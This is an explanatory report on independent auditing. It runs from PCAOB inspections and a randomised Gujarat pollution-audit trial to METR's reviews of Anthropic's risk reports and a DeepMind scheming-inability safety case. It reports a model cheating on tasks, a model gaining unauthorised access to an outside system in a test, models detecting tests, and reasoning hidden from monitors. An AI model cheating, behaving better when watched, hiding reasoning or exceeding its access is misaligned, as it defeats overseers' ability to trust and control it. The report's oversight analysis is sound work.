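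Enforcement also slowed. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed actions over audits in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. In August 2026, the board was reported to be planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). Its plan for 2026 to 2030 directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

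Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control (its internal rules for checking its own audits) and to use individual files mainly to confirm that the system works. He compares this to aviation regulators, who examine an airline's maintenance records rather than inspecting a sample of its aircraft before take-off. Such a review might have caught Andersen's rule letting partners overrule the experts. But Haddon-Cave complained after the Nimrod crash that audits looked at process and neglected substance, and the reviewers who praised the Edinburgh tram's risk monitoring made a similar mistake.

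The PCAOB may also remove a check on the systems it plans to rely on. As adopted in 2024, its new quality control standard, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their systems. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has proposed dropping that requirement. Logothetis has promised to keep "a baseline of traditional file reviews", according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. The size of that baseline matters because a firm can have a sound written rule about listening to its experts, and an inspector may have to read a particular client's file to discover that a partner ignored it.

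## The Gujarat pollution audits: a randomised test of who pays the auditor

Unlike the American reforms of 2002, a reform of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat had a comparison group. In 2009 the state's pollution regulator let a team of economists randomly assign about half of several hundred factories to a new way of hiring auditors, while the rest kept the old one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

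### How plants bought their audits

According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the trial's funders, farmers went to court in 1995 because the state had let factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court then required yearly audits of the plants most likely to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

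As safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry asked the court to scrap the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up.

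### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not which readings the colleges would choose.

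In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. They scored each auditor on each pollutant:

*score = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of backcheck readings*

The standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary, so a score of −1 means the auditor understated pollution by that amount. The researchers averaged the scores across pollutants. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

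Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at a sample of control plants. These readings did not affect anyone's pay, and they showed how honestly auditors reported under the old system.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of that limit, but backchecks found only 19% in that range. The backchecks found 59% of plants over the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%. Accurate readings could also have bunched just below the limit if plants spent just enough on filters to comply, or if the government had set the limit at a level that suited industry, but the backchecks would then have shown the same bunching.

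The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, even though overstating a plant's pollution does not help the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure slightly under the limit was cheaper than measuring. If so, some of the false readings came from auditors saving themselves work. Changing who pays would not fix that, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee can still invent readings without visiting the plant.

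### What the reform changed

The next table combines the paper's estimates for all the air and water pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the reform |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the backcheck | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 31 points. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, which could distort the comparison. Reweighting the sample to allow for this lowered the estimated cut to 19 points.

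These figures also give a rough estimate of the chance that a review exposes a fault. Under the old system, 44% of readings were actually over the limit and auditors reported 15% as over, so they exposed at most about a third of the violations. Under the reform, they exposed at most 86%. Both are upper bounds because some reported violations may have been mistakes.

Nine audit firms worked in both groups at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the reform, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme. The evidence on the size of the understatement is weaker. Control auditors understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the reform reduced this by 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.35). Comparing each firm only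 with itself gives a reduction of 0.15, which could be due to chance.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits (95% interval 0.02 to 0.41). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the MIT research centre that helped to run the trial, reports a 28% fall. This result is less robust than the one about false reports. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

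The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. They faced the greatest risk of penalties from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the board responded with a closure warning or a power cut less than 10% of the time. It did so over 70% of the time for plants at more than ten times the limit.

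### What the trial cannot separate

The trial changed more than who paid the auditor. Auditors under the reform also earned nearly twice the usual fee, could not lose the client, and knew that somebody might repeat their work in a backcheck. Random assignment meant that auditors had less to lose by reporting a fault, and backchecks made it riskier for them to stay silent. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

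Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without backchecks, auditors could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable even with some backchecks. The argument is sensible, but the trial did not test it.

Accuracy pay started a year after the other reforms, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group drifted down through the first year as plants cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.44) at the start of the second. The control group showed no jump. But the researchers also reassigned auditors that season and showed them how they would have scored in the first year, and either change could have contributed. Reported pollution was higher in the reformed group than in the control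 group from the first season, so accuracy pay cannot explain the whole effect of the reforms.

There is less evidence on backchecks alone. When the colleges began their surprise visits to control plants, audit firms whose clients had just been visited became more accurate at other control plants, presumably because they realised that somebody might check those too.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but it also needed the agreement of the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, and that took until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants have paid a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would also be double-checked. Four years later, 3ie found that officials were still reading the reports at their desks and nobody was repeating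 measurements on site. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable".

Gujarat therefore adopted an untested combination. The 80% figure applies only to the whole package, but the board left out the part most likely to catch an auditor who invents readings.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model and changed nothing. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued India's national Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment. But the rules also list audits that the project's own promoter assigns, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. In March 2026 the government chose an agency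 to run the scheme, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. In late May the council was still telling auditors that application forms would be available soon.

### Which parts of a safety case can be backchecked

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because a college could return to the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment and expect a similar reading. Parts of an AI safety case can be rechecked in the same way. If one reviewer has approved the coding agent's safety case, a second could repeat those parts to find out whether the first did the work.

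| Claim the first reviewer accepted | How the second could check it |
|---|---|
| The monitor blocked 196 of 200 harmful changes | Run the same changes again on the same version |
| In a staff survey, 38 of 50 engineers had seen no suspicious changes | Recount the original answers and ask some of the engineers again |
| The agent never saw the monitor's verdicts in training | Search the training records |
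| Customers keep the monitor running | Inspect the settings of a random sample of customers |
| The engineers' harmful changes are as subtle as the agent's own would be | Nothing to repeat; this needs a new experiment |
| The team has considered every serious way the agent could do harm | No measurement would settle it |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | No measurement would settle it |

Test results are the easiest to repeat, provided the developer keeps the old version of the model and the test materials. The second result need not match the first exactly. If the monitor really blocks 98% of such changes, a fresh set of 200 would usually give between 192 and 200 blocks, so a result of 170 would need explaining. Recounting survey responses takes even less work, and is worth doing because a miscounted staff survey has already come up in the review of an Anthropic risk report.

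Descriptions of training are harder to check. One record of the agent seeing a verdict would disprove the table's claim that it never saw one, but a sample with no such record would not rule one out in the records left unsearched. The developer also keeps those records, so the second reviewer needs the originals rather than a summary prepared for the review.

The last two claims in the table can't be checked by taking a measurement again, as a chimney reading can. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 a year, but the true figure is one in 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.9% likely at the first rate and 90% likely at the second, so they would be almost no evidence of which rate is right. Another expert could make the judgement afresh, but two experts may agree only because they share an assumption.

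The same problem affects AI reviewers, which might otherwise make second opinions very cheap. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that an AI auditor built on the same underlying model as the system it audits is likely to share its blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%.

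A second reviewer who repeats a test exactly also repeats its flaws. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, which is one reason the colleges came unannounced. An AI model may likewise behave better when it detects a test, and repeating that test would produce the same reassuring result. Some of the second reviewer's tasks should therefore come from customers' ordinary work.

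The rarer the errors, the more claims reviewers need to sample. Backchecking 20% was enough in Gujarat because false readings were widespread. If five claims in a safety case are false, a 20% chance of checking each one gives about a 67% chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 20%, and the whole argument might depend on that claim. Reviewers would do better to always check the few claims that everything else depends on and sample the rest.

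Paying for accuracy has a drawback in safety case reviews that it did not have in Gujarat, where the auditors' job was mostly measuring. A reviewer who earns a bonus for matching backchecks will spend more effort recounting surveys and less looking for hazards that nobody has listed. A reviewer hired to attack the argument therefore probably needs a flat fee, though a bonus would suit a contractor hired to repeat tests.

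Random assignment and pooled fees do not require repeating anything, so they should transfer more easily. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. The difficulty is that Gujarat had dozens of audit firms doing a standard job, whereas a lottery among a handful of AI reviewers could assign a biology specialist to examine a coding agent. The regulator could avoid this by drawing only from reviewers with the right skills. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client takes time to understand, as an AI developer would.

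Better reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the state pollution board was willing to punish the worst offenders. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the power or water of about one in ten sample plants. A developer that can release its model regardless of the review has much less reason to fix the faults the reviewer finds.

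## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced AI systems can do, reviewed risk reports from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, three times between October 2025 and May 2026. Each review came after Anthropic had released the models in question. METR can read the reports, ask questions and publish an opinion, but it can't enforce its findings as Gujarat's pollution board could when it cut off a factory's power after a bad audit.

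The first two reviews covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, and helps cause a later catastrophe. For example, it might plant a back door in the company's code or corrupt the data used to train the next model. The third review covered automated research and the worry that AI could advance dangerous fields, including AI development itself, faster than anyone can manage.

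### October 2025: a checklist and one interview

Anthropic's pilot report argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Its three main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

Anthropic gave METR a good deal of nonpublic evidence for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), including the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. The review ran from 20 August to 28 October.

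METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR's judgement depended on and that an outsider could not easily check. It had used a similar list when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. For each assumption, Anthropic had to answer whether it could confirm it and briefly explain why. The list included these:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly hide a dangerous ability.
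- The model did no large amount of computation beyond the written reasoning that METR could read.
- Anthropic had not trained the model directly to make that reasoning look acceptable.
- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose in a test.
- Anthropic was not holding back anything else that a researcher would consider essential.

A checklist makes it harder to omit information. BAE's staff could leave the number of open hazards out of their Nimrod presentation without saying anything false, but they would have had to lie to hide it if QinetiQ had asked for it in writing. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so the public cannot hold the company to them. But METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, which gave anyone who knew that one was wrong a chance to object.

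One of Anthropic's answers to METR turned out to be wrong, or at least too confident. Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can check it for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing down bad plans, the model may learn to leave them out of the text while still acting on them. Anthropic first said it had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published more about the problem.

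METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is a weak check, because if one in five of the relevant employees knew something that contradicted the checklist, it would have a 20% chance of reaching one of them, compared with nearly 90% for ten interviews.

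The follow-up questions were more useful than the interview, but they worked because Anthropic checked again and reported what it found. A company determined to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems on its own data, but decided against it after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the two were looking for different behaviour.

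METR agreed that the risk was very low. It mainly objected that Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad aims almost by instinct, without showing them in its written reasoning, and might recognise tests in the same way. METR thought this was unlikely and that Opus 4 was in any case too limited to do serious damage.

### March 2026: reassurance from weeks of public use

The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and asked more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but makes two major objections to the supporting argument.

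METR had doubts about Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests Anthropic uses to find out whether a model behaves as intended. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests, which would weaken the evidence from them. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

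METR's other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey, which METR did not trust to detect a dangerous ability as it emerged. The report also made few predictions that a test could prove wrong.

Anthropic's private answers did not always reassure METR. The company told METR that an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's real score was probably lower than the published one. This made the model look slightly less dangerous, but it also made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments in the report. That seems the right response, since a mistake that exaggerates the danger still suggests that other mistakes may have been missed.

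METR added that it was more confident because, as its summary puts it, the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". This is good evidence against common, easily seen failures, but much weaker evidence about sabotage, because most of the report's eight routes to catastrophe involve the model's work inside Anthropic or another powerful organisation. Millions of harmless customer conversations would reveal little about whether a model had subtly weakened an internal safety experiment.

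A lack of known incidents can also mean that nobody has looked hard enough. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not discover the incident until August, so METR could not have known about it in March. METR's statement about public use was still accurate, since the incident happened in a test, but the lack of known incidents was less reassuring than it seemed.

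The discovery also counts in favour of outside review. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three similar incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap while assembling material to share with METR, before METR had read any of it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

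Evidence from public use also arrives only after release, so a reviewer who needs it cannot advise on whether to release a model. For a model that stays inside the company, such evidence may never exist. The August 2026 risk report covers one such model, Model 2, which Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic intends to use Model 2 only internally.

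### May 2026: a survey of 16 employees

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that neither Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Claude model posed more than a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds a weakness in nearly every step of the argument.

| Step in Anthropic's argument | METR's view |
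|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff do not think Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, so it cannot fully automate AI research | The conclusion is right, but the survey is too weak to establish it |
| If AI cannot fully automate AI research, the risk is low for now | AI could run every experiment while people only chose the direction, and progress might still speed up enormously |
| AI research is an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research | Probably right, but the report needs an explicit argument, ideally with evidence |
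| The risk of a catastrophe is therefore very low | METR agrees, but needed evidence from outside the report |

Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees. Opus 4.6 already scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer show its limits. The survey asked whether the model could serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it.

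Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three others thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

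One of the five had not answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR wrote that the accurate result was fifteen people who put the chance below 50%, some of them after follow-up, and one who did not answer directly.

METR had also discussed the survey in its March review, where it said that all five had changed their answers. It repeated the mistake even though it had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions by then. Readers of the published report had no way to discover the missing answer. METR learned of it only during the May review, when it received the survey questions and details of the follow-up.

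Contacting only those five people also meant that Anthropic could correct mistakes in only one direction. If some of the eleven people who chose the lowest answer had misread the question too, their answers would have stood, because nobody followed up with them. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations, and people may find it harder to give a worrying answer to a colleague than on a form.

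The wording probably biased the answers in the same direction. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed the company's next level of safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing a minor problem and the coarse answers a significant one.

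### What sixteen noes would show

Suppose the survey had gone perfectly, with a random sample of staff, neutral wording and sixteen immediate noes. A few colleagues outside the sample might still have said yes. If 17% of such staff would say yes, each person in the sample would have an 83% chance of saying no, and the chance of sixteen noes in a row would be

*0.83 to the sixteenth power ≈ 0.05*

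Sixteen clear noes therefore give an upper 95% bound of about 17% on the share of such staff who would say yes. Counting only fifteen raises the bound to 18%, so the missing answer matters more as a sign of careless reporting than for its effect on the bound. The follow-up matters far more, because five yeses out of sixteen is 31%, with an upper bound of about 55%.

These percentages describe how many employees would give a certain answer. They don't bound the risk, because that answer covers everything from 0% to just under 50%. If all sixteen had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, all would have ticked the lowest box. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

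A finer scale would still only record opinions. METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge such effects well, especially the most a model can do when they have had little time with it. If the staff share a mistaken impression of a new model, surveying more of them would measure that impression more precisely but not correct it. And even a good estimate of whether the model could replace a junior researcher would not establish the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on many other things.

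METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion from that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a whole field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data, which helped but were not enough.

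METR calls a problem "critical" only if it is likely to change the report's key conclusion, and "significant" if it creates real uncertainty without being likely to change that conclusion. None of the three reviews contains a critical issue. But METR said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information in May, and would have rated some issues as critical if Anthropic's response had not been convincing. The lack of critical issues therefore shows that METR thought the model was safe enough, but not that Anthropic had proved it. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter method, the unanswered doubts about the survey would have left the top claim unsupported.

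### Better reports or softer reviews?

In all three cases, METR showed Anthropic its criticisms before publication, Anthropic changed its report or promised to, and METR removed some of the criticisms.

| Review | Issues in the earlier version | Issues in the later version | Did METR publish both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | No |
| March 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | Yes |
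| May 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | Yes |

A falling count could mean that Anthropic had fixed its mistakes or that the reviewer had given way, and the October numbers don't show which. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than the difference suggests, but nobody outside can compare the drafts. The best evidence of real improvement is the correction about training pressure. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) also acknowledges edits made in response to the reviews, and METR stated that Anthropic's check before publication had not led METR to change its conclusions or tone.

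METR published both versions of its March review and a list of what it had removed. The first version objected, for example, that Anthropic traced dangerous goals mainly to one stage of training when they might also arise in others. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped this objection and moved from mostly agreeing with the related claim to agreeing with it. METR also removed a request for testable claims about which abilities sabotage would require, but kept its broader complaint that the report made too few testable predictions. It kept both major objections and its overall conclusion.

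METR dropped some objections for reasons that readers cannot assess. For example, it had wanted an explanation of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and it withdrew the objection after Anthropic gave it one privately. The explanation may have been good, but it did not appear in the risk report, so the review became milder although the public case had not changed. METR did label the issues it had resolved in this way.

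The changes in May made the report more accurate but did not strengthen its argument. The survey still had 16 respondents and the same lowest answer. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing survey answer and to describe the software improvements as "modest", so it removed one issue for each change. METR advised people to read its original review, which covers Anthropic's first version of the report.

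On balance, the two reviews from 2026 seem to reflect better reports more than softer reviewing. METR's criticism of the evidence also became harsher between October and May, which one wouldn't expect from a reviewer trying to please. Publishing the first version alongside the last is an easy safeguard, because it lets readers judge each change themselves.

Publishing both versions does not change the fact that, after several rounds of comments, METR was assessing a text it had helped to improve. Ridge had a much more serious conflict when it relied on a contract price based on its own estimate, but a reviewer can similarly become attached to an argument it has helped to shape. A new reviewer for the final version would be less likely to overlook what the first had missed.

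### Confidentiality and the veto

METR and Anthropic had signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so METR had to let Anthropic read every review before publication. In October 2025 the two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look only for confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes.

The 2026 terms gave Anthropic more explicit power to redact sensitive details and to veto publication altogether. METR could tell readers if Anthropic had redacted anything. METR said that the process was still a pilot and that it aimed to limit Anthropic's power to redactions in future. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic requested no redactions in May, and it allowed both reviews to be published.

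Even an unused veto can affect a review, because a reviewer who knows that harsh wording could block publication has a reason to soften it. Another of METR's terms with Anthropic reduced this risk by allowing METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. People would then have asked why if the review had not appeared.

METR is a non-profit that asks the public for donations, and none of its three reviews mentions a fee from Anthropic. If Anthropic pays no fee, METR has no future income from it to protect, which removes the main pressure in DeAngelo's account of auditing. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to see the next confidential report, and access may matter as much to a research organisation as fees do to an accounting firm.

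In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is not meaningfully independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably have forced METR to step aside.

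Critics are plainly right that METR lacks authority, since it can only publish. The social ties are also a fair reason for caution, especially after the experiments in which auditors' loyalties affected their private judgement. But METR told readers that the evidence in a published report did not support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey. The May review shows that METR can criticise Anthropic despite those ties. The reviews don't show whether METR would tell the public that a model was too dangerous to use, because it has agreed each time that the risk was low.

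### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Section 3.6 of version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, covers external review. Anthropic intends to work towards regular public reviews of its risk reports and calls the practice an experiment.

A review is required in only two situations. The first is when the model is "highly capable" and the report is significantly redacted. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible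 Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

This trigger is narrow: a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not set it off, however much Anthropic redacted, unless the model also met the test for automated research. Anthropic can also change the test. In the July version, it clarified that steady overall AI progress does not cross the threshold, even if AI tools have made that progress much faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic explains that it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and that something else may be slowing progress by an equal amount. That position is coherent, but the company that would face the review also defines when it is due. Thezvi expects Anthropic and other leading developers to adjust or ignore a threshold if a model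 crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

The other compulsory reviews are those requested by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Longterm Wiki, the trust dates from 2023 and has growing power over who sits on Anthropic's board. Since April 2026, it has been able to demand a public or private review of all or part of a risk report. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them.

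Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have expertise in testing AI systems and a reason to be candid. Its example of an unsuitable reviewer is one whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy also rules out family members, romantic partners and housemates of Anthropic's staff. It does not rule out ordinary friendships or a shared workplace, so the ties METR has disclosed would not necessarily disqualify it.

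Under these rules, Anthropic may withhold information from reviewers only when the law or the protection of its legal rights requires it. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. Because this rules out a veto by Anthropic, a compulsory review should give METR more freedom than it had in March or May.

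The timetable is less favourable. Anthropic must send the report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, so the comments could arrive 37 days after the board received the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally have approved the report before passing it on. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. Thirty days may also be too short, since METR took 52 days from the start of the May review to the versions it sent for publication review, and 69 days for the October review.

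The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Nobody has to delay a release because a reviewer objects, so an unfavourable review affects the decision only if it persuades or embarrasses the people in charge. A lender's engineer, by contrast, can stop the next payment by refusing to sign.

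### Reviews since May

When Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, the Trust had not used its new power. Thezvi urged it to use that power next time, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* listed an external review first among the things that would settle the doubts the report had raised. METR has since reviewed two sections of the report, but it is unclear whether the Trust asked for either review. The report also includes Claude's critique of the misalignment section, which is a doubtful second opinion because Claude is the system under examination.

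*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was METR's first assessment of the August report. The reviewers described their assessment as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic still had a veto but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during publication review.

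By then, Anthropic had agreed to give a METR team "employee-like access". It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that this access had begun and that METR would publish its results. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, says that the team has six people with almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their analysis.

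The new access led to a sharper disagreement. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such disagreements matter because much of the scaling policy depends on Anthropic's own judgement of when a model has crossed a threshold.

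It also involved much more secrecy. On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its own study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

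Any reader of METR's spring review could work out that sixteen answers of "under 50%" proved very little. Most of the best evidence in the November study is redacted, so readers have to rely much more on METR's judgement. A second reviewer with the same access could repeat part of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and report whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions.

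## The DeepMind safety case: a review made from published material

The six people who reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in early 2026 had very little beyond the published paper, whereas METR could question Anthropic's staff and read passages that Anthropic had removed from its public reports. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the six reviewers' methods and findings.

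### An argument that the model is not able to scheme

An AI system is scheming if it covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Because it is hard to show that a model has no such aims, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried in May 2025 to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it had them. They considered three ways it might cause such harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, and steering people into bad decisions.

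DeepMind's safety case argues that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would need to hide its actions from its overseers as well as the most skilled humans could, and it would need at least basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment. The safety case then argues that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. If severe harm requires both, lacking either one is enough to prevent it.

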